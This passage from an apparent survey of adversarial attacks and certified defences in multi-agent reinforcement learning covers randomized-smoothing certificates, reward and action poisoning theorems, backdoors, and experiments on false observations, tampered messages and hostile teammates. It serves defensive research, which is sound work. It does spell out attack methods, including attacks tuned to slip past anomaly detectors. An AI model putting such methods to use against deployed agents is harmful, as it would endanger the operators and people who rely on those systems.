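| Game | Agents | Algorithm | Certified alteration | Guaranteed reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2 | VDN | 0.0309 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
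| Checkers | 2 | QMIX | 0.0384 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| Switch | 4 | VDN | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Switch | 4 | QMIX | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The guaranteed rewards are very close to what the attack achieved, so the bounds are fairly tight. In the last row, however, the certificate guarantees only poor performance. The certified alterations are small, but the attacker may use them on every agent at every step. For four agents over 200 steps, alterations of 0.036 have a combined Euclidean length of about 1.0.

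The search also seems to have a gap. When it follows an agent's two most-voted actions, it computes a radius within which those two together keep more than half of the votes, but a third action can still win within that radius. If those two receive 28% and 27% of the votes, a third action with 45% wins, and the search never explored it. Requiring the pair to keep more than two thirds of the votes would rule this out but make the radius smaller.

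Research on certificates for single agents continued in 2025 and 2026. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have a larger certified radius. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds the expected utility of the total reward, so an operator can give very bad runs more weight than a plain average would.

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, used the certified radius as a training signal for a team of four robots finding their way across an 8 × 8 grid. An ordinary policy brought 95.8% of the robots to their goals without an attack, but only 2.5% under the strongest attack. Training against attacks raised the success rate under that attack to 59.2%, and adding the certified radius to the training objective raised it to 77.5%.

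These are test results, not guarantees. Ahmed points out that the certificates apply to a smoothed version of the policy, while the robots use the unsmoothed one. The certificates also cover only one robot's action at a time. The size of the certified changes also differs from the size of the attacks tested. The strongest attack could change each value in a robot's view by 0.2. For a view of 5 × 5 cells with three values per cell, this gives a total change with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, so a certificate would have to cover changes larger than that to include this attack.

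### Treating the team as one agent

We can treat a cooperative team as a single agent whose observation combines all the robots' observations and whose action combines all their actions. Any certificate that assumes nothing about how the agent works internally should then cover the team.

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues suits teams because it does not require the Markov property. They mention multi-agent settings only as future work, but the extension is simple. If each robot adds independent Gaussian noise to its own observation, the noise on the combined observations is spread equally in every direction, as the proof requires. The robots can do this without a central controller or links to one another. The operator runs the whole team many times with noise, counts how often it achieves the desired outcome, and applies the formula once.

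This removes several of the difficulties. There is only one certificate, so errors do not accumulate over robots or steps. The outcome describes the whole run, so the operator need not work out how one robot's action affects the team's reward. When each robot serves its own ward, the outcome can be "every ward received at least five parcels", which protects the worst-off ward directly. Because the budget limits the total alteration, the bound covers all $3^{200}$ possible sequences of victims, including those in which the attacker switches robots at every step.

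The main drawback is that the attacker's combined budget grows with the team. Suppose the attacker can alter each robot's observations by a total of 0.5 over the run, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the team succeeds in 95% of noisy runs without an attack. For one robot, the guaranteed success rate is 74%. For three, the combined budget is $0.5\sqrt{3} = 0.87$ and the guarantee falls to 47%, and for twelve it falls to 3%. Larger teams are also likely to succeed less often even without an attack, because the noise is more likely to confuse at least one robot.

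Certifying the joint action at each step shrinks the certified radius further. Mu and colleagues describe this approach and reject it, partly because it gives every agent the same radius, even if some are more robust than others. Suppose each of ten robots keeps its favourite action in 90% of noisy samples, independently of the others. All ten favourites appear together in only 35% of samples. The standard procedure of Cohen and colleagues requires more than half, so it would abstain. One could instead directly bound the frequency of the second most common joint action. This is at most 3.9%, which gives a radius of about $0.69\sigma$ for the whole team, compared with $1.28\sigma$ for a single robot.

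The reduction also assumes that only the false observations differ from the operator's trials. A rival courier's robot can be part of the environment and react to the team, as long as it follows the same rule as in the trials. The certificate no longer applies if that robot learns a new way to block the doorway, or if one of the team's own robots continues to learn. The bound also does not cover an attacker who corrupts the training data, although an operator who tests the finished policies at least measures the damage that shows up in those tests.

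An attacker who has broken into a robot's software can wait until the robot has added the noise and then cancel it, which violates the assumption that the attacker acts before the noise is added. The bound also doesn't cover a hostile robot 3, because its moves use none of the budget $B$.

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) study teams that must keep a safety cost, such as a count of collisions, below a limit. They report an upper bound on how much false observations can add to that cost. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the alterations and to the square of the number of agents attacked. Tripling the size of the alterations triples the bound, while attacking three agents instead of one can multiply it by nine.

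Zhu and colleagues suggest that attacking more agents may therefore do more harm than altering observations more strongly. An upper bound alone cannot show this, since the actual harm might grow more slowly than the bound. But quadratic growth is plausible for collisions, because the number of pairs of robots that can collide also grows roughly with the square of the number of robots.

### When most messages are honest

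Guarantees that cover only small changes are poorly suited to messages. In the system that Standen and colleagues attacked, messages consist of 1s and −1s, so an attacker needs a budget of at least 2 to replace one valid message with another. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 95% success rate without an attack, the guaranteed success rate for a budget of 2 is under 1%.

A defence can instead limit the number of false messages and allow the attacker to write anything in them. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* describes the certifiable defence by Sun and colleagues (2023) in these terms: the agent aggregates its responses to many randomly reduced sets of messages. The reason why this can work is a counting argument. Suppose a robot receives $n$ messages, of which $C$ are false, and considers every set of $k$ messages. The share of sets that contain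 no false message is

$$\binom{n-C}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If this share is more than half, any action that wins more than half of the votes has the support of at least one set of entirely honest messages. With ten messages, two of them false, and sets of two, the honest share is 28 out of 45, or 62%. With three false messages, it falls to 47% and the guarantee no longer holds. Using one message at a time would tolerate up to four false messages, but each vote would be based on much less information.

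The hospital team is too small for this defence because each robot receives only two messages, so a single false one makes up half of them. A fourth robot would help, since two out of three messages would then be honest. Even so, the guarantee concerns where the chosen action came from, and an action that one honest message supports may still be bad if that message left out something important.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) addresses this last problem by explicitly assuming that the honest agents' answers cluster around the correct one. It proves that, in systems where several agents answer parts of a user's task, the answer its method selects is then close in meaning to the correct answer with high probability. Assumptions of this kind are hard to avoid, because a vote among honest but incompetent agents is unreliable. An operator can also measure whether the assumption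 holds before relying on the guarantee.

A hostile teammate can depart from the team's plan as well as send false messages, and the operator may not know which robot it is. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) models a fixed but unknown group of team members who see the team's planned actions and may replace their own just before carrying them out. The learner sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but not who is hostile or what they actually did. The paper proves that no algorithm can certify the team's security from this information alone if the attacks are unrestricted. In the hospital, for example, if robot 3 cooperates throughout the trial period and turns hostile afterwards, the trial records look exactly like those of an honest team.

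## Theory of poisoning when several agents learn

Certificates for trained teams do not cover attacks on the training data. Researchers have proved separate limits on poisoning, and the clearest ones again come from work on image classifiers.

### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into parts, train a separate classifier on each part, and return the label with the most votes. The part an example goes to depends only on the example itself. Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part and at most one vote. If label A has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up B has $n_B$, A still wins after any number of additions and removals up to

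$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if ties go to B and 0 if they go to A. With 60 votes against 30, the result tolerates 15 changes, or 14 if ties go to B. Replacing an image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

The bound holds no matter how much the attacker knows. It needs no confidence level, because Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random seed, so the same data always produces the same votes. An operator can also compute it from data that may already be poisoned. If the attacker made no more changes than the bound allows, training on clean data would have given the same label.

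On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 additions or removals. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, it certified at least half of the test images against nine.

### When a policy gathers its own data

The proof relies on the other examples staying the same when the attacker changes one. This is true of a folder of photographs but not of a robot that learns while it works. If an attacker falsifies one reward on the first morning and robot 1 learns to avoid the east corridor, all of its later records come from other corridors. The attacker altered one record, but the poisoned and clean training sets may differ in almost every later one, across all the parts. Robots 2 and 3 also meet robot 1 in different places, so their records change too.

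The theorem still holds here, but its budget counts differences between two data sets, and a single false reward can use up the entire budget.

Offline learning avoids this problem because its record is fixed in advance. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the record into parts, keeping each run whole, then trains one policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. If a false reading at step 10 changed the next 190 steps, the attack still counts as one altered run. However, this count is too low if the robots that gathered the record were learning at the time, because one altered run would then have changed later runs.

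COPA certifies either the action in a given state or a lower limit on the total reward, which it finds by searching the runs that a poisoned vote could produce. The same corrupted policies vote at every step, so if each state in a run tolerates $K$ changes to the data, those $K$ changes cannot alter any action in the run. The attacker's budget therefore does not grow with the length of the run, whereas it does when the attacker can alter every observation. A longer run is still more likely to include a state where the vote is close. COPA can pool votes over several recent steps to widen the margin, but computing the exact reward bound is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

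The action certificates should extend to a cooperative team, since the proof makes no assumptions about how the training algorithm works. Each part of the data would train a whole team, and the certificates for all the robots would hold at the same time. But teams trained on different parts may settle on different conventions. If 52 of 100 teams keep left in corridors and 48 keep right, the vote tolerates at most two changes, even though every team avoids collisions.

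Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that COPA's reward bound applies only to discrete actions and deterministic environments. They use differential privacy instead of a vote. Noise added during training limits how much a set number of changed records can alter the probability of any resulting policy. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, the expected return $J$ after poisoning satisfies

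$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\big(J(\pi) - b\,\delta\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy from clean data, $\tilde\pi$ is the policy from poisoned data, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure how much the changed records can matter. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a return of 12 cannot fall below 7.3. Doubling the number of poisoned records doubles $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee falls to 4.4.

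In their experiments, Liu and colleagues could guarantee that performance fell by no more than half with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But $J$ is an average over the noise in training as well as over runs, so a hospital that trains and installs one policy could get less than the guaranteed figure.

### One learner and a false reward signal

Analysing attacks on a robot that learns online requires a different kind of result, one that counts the attacker's actions instead of describing the final data. The usual assumption is that the robot has low regret, where regret is the reward it would have earned with the best policy minus the reward it earned. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of runs $T$, for example in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so its average regret per run shrinks towards zero.

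*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) characterises when an attacker can exploit such a learner in linear Markov decision processes, where the expected reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in features of the state and action. The attacker knows the environment and can replace any reward. An environment is attackable if the attacker can make any no-regret learner follow a chosen policy in all but a vanishing share of runs, at a total cost that is also a vanishing share of $T$.

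Whether this is possible depends on an optimisation problem, which is to find false reward weights that maximise the margin $\epsilon$ by which the attacker's chosen action is better than every alternative in every state the chosen policy visits. The weights must stay within the normal size limit and leave the reward for the chosen action unchanged. The environment is attackable if and only if the maximum $\epsilon$ is positive.

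If the attacker leaves the reward for its target action unchanged, it has to alter few rewards, because it changes them only when the learner picks another action, and a good learner does that less and less often.

As an example of a robust case, suppose a robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its model treats reward as a straight-line function of speed. Medium speed is halfway between the other two, so its reward is always their average and can never be the highest. An attacker therefore cannot make the robot prefer medium speed with a small amount of poisoning. If the model gave each speed its own reward, this protection would disappear, because the attacker could lower the rewards for slow and fast driving independently.

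According to the proof sketch, the impossibility half of the theorem means only that when the largest $\epsilon$ is negative, at least one standard learner resists every low-cost attack. Other learners might not. "Robust" also means only that the attack cost grows in proportion to $T$, and a determined attacker may accept a small cost on every run. Limits on how the attacker chooses the false rewards matter too. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that backdoor attacks with rewards of one fixed size fail in some environments.

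### Changing actions, rewards or both

With several learners, the attacker has to make the chosen behaviour attractive to all of them at once. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies Markov games with $m$ agents whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can change actions before they reach the environment or rewards before they reach the agents. The size of an attack is the number of changed actions plus the total size of the changes to rewards.

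They prove that for some games and some target policies, no attack on actions alone can succeed if the average amount of tampering shrinks toward zero over time, even if the attacker knows the whole game. The same holds for attacks on rewards alone if the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Both results cover attackers whose rule depends only on the current situation.

Suppose the attacker wants robot 1 to wait in a lay-by, where it earns 0. Since 0 is the minimum reward, no alternative can look worse than waiting. The attacker could raise the reward for waiting, but would then have to alter it at every step for as long as robot 1 waited.

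Liu and Lai also give conditions under which attacks do succeed. Here $R(T)$ is a limit on each agent's regret, with $T$ now counting steps:

| What the attacker changes | Main condition | Expected cost is at most | Increase from 3 to 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Every state has a joint action that is worse than the target for every agent, by at least $\Delta$ | $2m^3R(T)/\Delta$ | 64 times |
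| Rewards, kept between 0 and 1 | All rewards are close together, leaving room for a margin $\eta$ | $m^2R(T)/\eta$ | 16 times |
| Both | The target pays every agent at least $R_{\min} > 0$ at every step | $2mR(T)/R_{\min}$ | 4 times |

An attacker who can change both needs a target policy but no prior knowledge of the game. An attacker with its own reward function but no target policy has to explore first. Against one learning algorithm, the amount of tampering it needs then grows in proportion to the number of runs raised to the power of two thirds.

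These are upper limits on how much manipulation an attack requires, so an attacker can rely on them. An operator needs a lower limit, which the impossibility theorems provide only for specially constructed games.

The conditions are also demanding. In a two-player zero-sum game, no joint action can be worse for both players, so the theorem on actions never applies. The theorem also requires the gap at each step to be at least as large as the sum of the largest gaps at all later steps, so the gaps must roughly double with each step back from the end of a run. Since no gap can exceed the number of steps remaining, $\Delta$ in a run of 20 steps is at most about 0.00008, and the bound on cost becomes very large.

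None of the three bounds is useful for the hospital. Its runs last 200 steps, so $\Delta$ would be vanishingly small. The condition for reward attacks requires all mean rewards to lie within about 0.005 of each other, but the hospital's are 0 and 1. The combined attack needs a positive reward at every step, and most steps give no reward. This doesn't show that the hospital is safe, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an attack.

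An attack on a single learner's actions is easier to guarantee because the replacement action has to hurt only that learner. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) requires only that every state has some action worse than the best acceptable one. Bandits choose repeatedly among options with no changing state, and attacking them requires even less manipulation. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) cites reward attacks on bandits in which the amount of manipulation grows only logarithmically.

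### One game, several prices

In the theorems so far, the amount of poisoning an attack needs depends on the environment and the learners' regret. With several agents, it also depends on the solution concept, the rule by which the learners turn a game into behaviour. A small game shows how large this effect can be.

Two agents each choose A or B and receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
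|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 2 |

The attacker wants both learners to play A, which would halve their reward. It can change the rewards in the training data, and the learners respond to differences of at least 0.1.

If (A, A) only has to be an equilibrium, the attacker does not have to change anything. An agent that switches to B while the other keeps playing A gets 0 instead of 1, so (A, A) is already an equilibrium, and the learners might end up there without any attack.

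If one controller picks the joint action with the highest reward, the reward for (A, A) has to be 0.1 higher than the reward for (B, B). It is currently 1 lower, so the rewards must change by 1.1 in total.

If A has to be dominant, each agent must prefer A whatever the other does. This is hardest to achieve when the other agent plays B, because playing B then earns 2 and playing A earns 0, so the attacker has to change the difference by 2.1. If each agent has its own copy of the reward, the attacker must do this for both copies, for a total change of 4.2. If both agents learn from one shared record, the attacker only has to lower the reward for (B, B) from 2 to −0.1, for a total change of 2.1.

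Making (A, A) the only equilibrium costs 2.1 either way. Once A is dominant for agent 1, agent 2 prefers A as well, so the attacker has to change only one agent's rewards.

| What the attacker needs | Cost with one shared record | Cost with a copy for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) is an equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| A controller prefers (A, A) | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| (A, A) is the only equilibrium | 2.1 | 2.1 |
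| A is dominant for both agents | 2.1 | 4.2 |

Readers can therefore interpret a poisoning budget only if they know the solution concept and how many copies of the reward the budget counts. With a shared record, a budget of 1.5 is enough to fool the controller but not to make A dominant. An operator who does not know which equilibrium the learners will choose has to use the first row's figure of 0.

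*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) analyses the most demanding version, dominance, for Markov games with $n$ agents. The attacker changes the rewards in a fixed data set, and changes to every agent's copy count towards the size of the attack. The attack must work for every game that is plausible given the data, so it covers cautious learners that allow for sampling error. Because these requirements are so strict, the attacker needs to assume only that agents never choose a dominated action.

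They prove that the attack is possible if

$$\iota \le 2b - (H+1)\rho$$

where $\iota$ is the required margin, rewards lie between $-b$ and $b$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\rho$ is the largest uncertainty about any average reward. With $b = 1$, $\iota = 0.1$ and 20 steps, $\rho$ can be at most about 0.09. Collecting more data reduces $\rho$ and so makes it easier to satisfy this condition, although the attacker then has more records to change. If the small game appears in the data with 1,000 records of each pair of actions, for example, 4.2 becomes 4,200.

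The cost can also grow quickly with the number of agents. For one family of data sets, Wu, McMahan and colleagues prove that it is at least

$$N H |S|\, n A^{n-1} (2b + 2\rho + \iota)$$

where each situation appears at least $N$ times, $|S|$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions per agent. With six actions, $nA^{n-1}$ is 108 for three robots and 6,480 for five. This is the kind of lower limit an operator wants, but it holds for data constructed to be expensive to poison, and only if the attacker insists on dominance. In other data sets the target is already dominant and the attack costs nothing.

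### Attackers who play the game

An attacker may not need access to anyone's data. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-player Markov game in which one player lies about its own rewards. For example, suppose a hospital robot chooses the left or right corridor and earns 1 if it avoids a rival courier. The rival earns 5 for blocking the robot in the left corridor and nothing otherwise. If the robot knows this, it goes right and the rival earns 0. If the rival falsely reports that it prefers the right corridor, the robot goes left and the rival blocks it and earns 5, even though the robot's own records and rewards are all genuine.

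McMahan and colleagues prove that the attacker can compute its best response to the victim's mistaken beliefs in time polynomial in the size of the game. They prove the same for finding the best lie among those that make one of the attacker's policies appear dominant. These theorems do not limit how much the attacker can lie, and they do not bound the damage.

The victim can obtain such a limit by ignoring the report and choosing the policy with the best worst case. A robot that chooses a corridor by coin toss earns 0.5 on average, whatever the rival does or claims. However, it still earns only 0.5 on average when the report is true, although it could have earned 1.

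An attacker can also influence what one agent learns through the behaviour of another. In Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker controls one agent while a second agent learns the best response to it. Suppose robot 2 earns 1 for choosing the same lift as robot 1 and $r$ for waiting in the corridor. The attacker controls robot 1, which normally takes lift A, and wants robot 2 to wait.

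Robot 1 takes one of the two lifts on at least half its trips, however it divides them. Robot 2 can earn at least 0.5 by going to that lift, so waiting is best by a margin of 0.1 only if $r$ is at least 0.6. If $r$ is 0.3, no behaviour by robot 1 can teach robot 2 to wait, but an attacker who could change rewards could raise $r$.

Mohammadi and colleagues measure the attacker's cost by how far robot 1 departs from its normal behaviour, and prove a lower limit:

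$$\text{Cost} \ge \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \cdot \frac{\chi}{\max|R| + \gamma \max|V|}$$

Here $\chi$ measures how much robot 2 would gain by departing from the target policy if robot 1 behaved normally, $R$ is robot 2's reward, and $V$ is its expected return under the target policy. With $r = 0.6$ and a single decision, $\gamma$ is 0 and $\chi$ is 0.4, so the cost is at least 0.2. The true cost is 1, because robot 1 has to change from always taking lift A to taking each lift half the time. The bound is loose, but it is useful to a defender because it is a lower limit. The paper also proves an upper limit for the special case in which robot 1's actions do not affect the next state and robot 2 visits every state whatever robot 1 does.

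Deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard in general. This does not protect systems from attack, because hardness concerns the worst cases and an attacker needs only one easy case. It may hinder the operator more than the attacker, since the operator would have to solve the same problem to show that no attack exists.

### Defences and what they protect

Most proved defences cover only one learner. Corruption-robust algorithms aim to learn a nearly optimal policy even if an attacker has altered a limited amount of data. COPA cites a 2021 proof by Xuezhou Zhang and others that, in linear environments, robustness against poisoning is harder to achieve offline than online. A plausible reason is that an offline learner cannot go back and check a suspicious record. Offline learning is still the setting where an operator can compute certificates. Liu and colleagues object that the theoretical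 bounds usually describe the gap to an ideal policy that nobody can compute, so the operator cannot get a usable number from them.

For games, Liu and Lai left defences to future work, and in 2022 Wu, McMahan and colleagues knew of none for their offline setting. The attack theorems suggest two precautions. Rejecting rewards outside the normal range rules out the attacks that always succeed. Securing either the action channel or the reward channel helps in games where an attacker must tamper with both.

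Differential privacy may also protect teams of agents from poisoning. The proof by Liu and colleagues requires only a bounded outcome and a private training algorithm, and the outcome could be a team's return. Qiao and Wang's private self-play algorithms are a possible starting point because they limit the influence of one episode's record, even though later policies depend on that record.

A simple robustness bound also applies to games learned from a fixed data set. Suppose the attacker can shift each average reward by at most $c$, and the learners find an exact equilibrium of the poisoned game. The poisoning can make switching to another action look worse than it is by up to $2c$, so no agent could gain more than $2c$ by switching in the true game. Over runs of $H$ steps, the limit is $2Hc$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker can falsify at most 0.1% of the records for each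 situation, then $c$ is at most 0.001, and the limit for a run of 200 steps is 0.4. The 0.1% cap must hold for each situation separately, or the attacker could concentrate on a rare situation.

This bound limits an agent's regret over its own choice, not the team's loss. The two are the same for a controller that picks the best joint action, so it loses at most $2c$. In the small game, the smallest even-handed attack shifts two rewards by 0.55 each, and the loss of 1 is within the limit of 1.1. The limit does not hold for separate learners, which can settle on (A, A) and lose half their reward even when $c$ is 0.

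## Experiments on trained teams and opponents

If an attack halves a team's reward in an experiment, the worst case is at least that bad. Most experiments on teams use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which every soldier is a separate agent that sees only its surroundings. The soldiers share one reward, at most 20 per battle, and fight a team controlled by the game's built-in program.

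### False observations

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, falsified what one member of a StarCraft team observed. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) compares what earlier attacks required. In its comparison, the attack by Lin and colleagues required every item listed (the policy, observations, actions, rewards and environment), while later attacks needed less.

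*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that works without access to the team's policy. The attacker records what the team members observe and do, trains copies of them, and uses the copies to work out how to mislead the originals. At every step it picks the agent whose mistake would do the most harm and falsifies only that agent's observation. Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting, but the attacker uses the full state of the game and the team's reward to learn which agent to attack. It may also control agents' actions while it prepares.

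They ran this attack and several older ones on eight tasks from StarCraft, a football simulator and a navigation benchmark. The table gives the win rates of the StarCraft teams, trained with QMIX, under attack at every step. The last column shows the results for Lin and colleagues' method.

| Team | No attack | One victim, chosen anew at each step | Random noise on every agent | One hostile teammate | One fixed victim |
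|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines | 100% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 32% |
| 9 mixed units | 100% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| 24 mixed units | 100% | 22% | 16% | 36% | 43% |
| 27 marines | 94% | 28% | 23% | 39% | 47% |

These teams still won between a quarter and a half of their battles when attacked with the method of Lin and colleagues, so the 0% win rate from 2020 does not hold for StarCraft teams in general. All the attacks did less damage to the two large teams. This is unsurprising for attacks on one agent, since one soldier in 27 matters less than one in eight.

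Random noise did surprisingly well and was the most damaging attack in the table against the large teams. However, it affected every agent and changed individual values by two to three times as much as the adaptive attack did, so the comparison doesn't separate the attacker's skill from the number of victims and the size of the changes. Noise was also much easier to detect. Chen and colleagues ran a detector that looks for unusual actions and scored it from 0 to 1, counting both missed attacks and false alarms. With 27 marines, the detector scored 0.91 against noise but only 0.36 against the adaptive attack.

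Andam and colleagues gave their attackers even less knowledge. The first can read and alter observations but never sees an action or a reward. It learns to predict what one agent observes from what the others observe, then alters the observations so that they stop agreeing. If two hospital robots had to lift a bed together, for example, each would see the bed in a different place. The second attacker cannot read anything, but it adds patterns that push the agents' observations in unrelated directions.

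They tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which agents forage for food on a grid, six in a robot warehouse and six StarCraft battles. Most of the teams had learned with MAPPO, which trains policies directly, unlike QMIX, which estimates returns. The first attack was nearly as effective as a white-box attack in two of the StarCraft battles, and 1,000 steps of recorded observations could be enough to prepare it. In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat an attack that copies the team's policy. The second attack consistently did more harm than random noise in the foraging and warehouse tasks, but struggled to do so in three of the StarCraft battles.

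Keeping a policy secret therefore gives a team little protection from an attacker who can already tamper with its sensors. Andam and colleagues explicitly leave out how the attacker gains that access.

Zhu and colleagues also used a white-box attacker, but theirs tries to raise a safety cost without lowering the reward. The victims had learned to keep that cost low while earning reward. In a simulated manipulation task with six agents, the researchers attacked three chosen at random. For one of the four algorithms tested, the average safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4 while the reward went from 618.7 to 626.6, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have had no reason to intervene.

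### Altered messages

Xue and colleagues took over one member of a team and trained it to send harmful messages while otherwise behaving as before. The attacker had no access to the inner workings of its teammates' networks. In a game where three predators must cooperate to catch prey, the team's return fell by 40% in one version and 33% in another. Xue and colleagues stopped training the attacker once the return had fallen to a preset level, so these figures are not the worst case. Early in training, when the false messages were still close to random noise, they did no obvious harm.

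The success rate of cars that exchanged messages at a road junction fell less, from 99.9% to 87.2% on a small map and from 94.9% to 88.8% on a large one.

In 2026, Standen and colleagues designed a white-box attack that chooses the victim agent, the messages and the timing. They compared it with attacks that used timing rules from single-agent research, which they extended to choose the victim as well. In the scenarios where the new attack did best, it improved on the others by 42% on average.

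The clearest result comes from a large junction with up to 20 cars that share their observations. Without an attack there were 0.14 collisions per run. The table shows what happened when the attacker interfered at about half of the time steps:

| How the attacker chose the car and the moment | Attacked actions that changed | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Standen and colleagues' method | 99% | 18.0 |
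| Gap between the best and worst action | 96% | 15.2 |
| Ratio of the best to the worst action | 100% | 0.16 |

A car can only stop or go, so every successful attack switches it to the other action. The difference of more than a hundredfold must therefore come from which cars the attacker chose and when. The third method changed every action it attacked but did almost no harm, presumably because it picked moments when stopping and going were equally safe. Under a certificate that protects each action, all those changes would be failures.

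The choice of messages mattered much less here. In a separate test with the same attack rate, picking messages at random gave a reward of −228, while picking the most sensitive ones did slightly less damage, with a reward of −218. But ranking the messages did help in a predator game with diagonal moves.

Some attacks improved the team's performance. In a navigation game, interference at a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2.0 for several of the methods. Standen and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, since a disturbance can move a team away from a mediocre policy. Teams that had learned to communicate in 1s and −1s also resisted well, but the attacker's budget was too small to turn one valid message into another.

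### Hostile teammates

An attacker who takes over a robot can harm its team through the robot's actions alone, without falsifying anything. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues replaced the actions of one agent in each of three small teams. Two teams had learned with MADDPG, an algorithm for agents with continuous actions, and the third with QMIX. The most effective attack reduced the reward by 33% in a navigation task, by about 86% in a task where two agents must mislead an opponent, and by up to 89.6% in StarCraft.

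Their StarCraft team had three marines and normally won 95.5% of its battles. When the attacker controlled one marine for a quarter of the time, the win rates were as follows:

| Attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Act badly at random moments | 32% | 47.5% |
| Act badly when the agent strongly prefers one action | 18% | 13.5% |
| Change the teammates' behaviour as much as possible | 19% | 13.5% |
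| Minimise the team's reward | 21% | 52.8% |

The black-box attacker could not see the other agents' policies or rewards, so it had to learn approximations by watching the agents. Two of the four attacks worked as well or better under this restriction, but the attack that depended directly on an estimate of the team's reward became much weaker. The timing rule in the second row, which comes from work on single agents, performed as well as any method designed for teams.

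Every method brought the win rate down to 0% when it controlled the marine all the time, but this is weak evidence of influence on the other two. Two marines would probably lose to three without any sabotage, and Liu and colleagues give no result for two marines fighting alone. The navigation task is more informative. Three agents normally covered an average of 1.61 of the three landmarks. If each contributes equally, losing one should leave about 1.07. With one hostile agent, the average fell to about 0.5, so the other two must have performed worse as well.

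However, an agent that always followed a random policy reduced coverage to 0.50, and the most damaging planned attack reduced it to 0.49. Much of the disruption seems to come from having an unpredictable teammate, whether or not it is adversarial. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) describes the same effect without an attacker. When one StarCraft agent broke down and acted at random, a teammate also stopped acting sensibly.

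The hostile teammate in Chen and colleagues' comparison comes from *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023). It learns, without access to the other agents' networks, to steer them towards the actions that would be worst for the team. The paper also tests the attack outside a simulator, which is rare, and reports the first successful attack on a real robot swarm.

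Chen and colleagues' results fit the earlier argument that a hostile robot is a stronger threat than false images sent to it. In all eight tasks, the hostile teammate did more damage than false observations sent to one fixed victim. An attacker that could only falsify observations but could switch victims at every step did more damage than either, so the freedom to switch apparently did more harm than full control of one agent.

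### Trained opponents

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reran the method of *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which rewards the attacking opponent only for winning. The attacker succeeded in 37% of sumo bouts, 51% of contests in which one player must get past the other, and 68% of penalty kicks. Its success rate in three driving tasks was between 27% and 33%.

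Jiang and colleagues then had a language model write a more detailed reward for each task, such as one that rewards the sumo attacker for unbalancing its victim. They also trained the attacker to concentrate on the moments when a mistake would harm the victim most. The attacker's success rate rose to 65%, 85% and 91% in the three contests and to between 54% and 60% in the driving tasks. The method needed only 32 calls to the language model. The attacker could see the victim's observations as well as its own, but a rival courier usually could not.

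These success rates do not measure the damage caused by the attacks, because the victims failed between 39% and 65% of the time without interference in a separate test. The same test shows that timing matters. Forcing the victim to act at random at randomly chosen moments raised its failure rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points, whereas forcing the same number of random actions at critical moments raised it by 23 to 35 points.

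### Attacks during training

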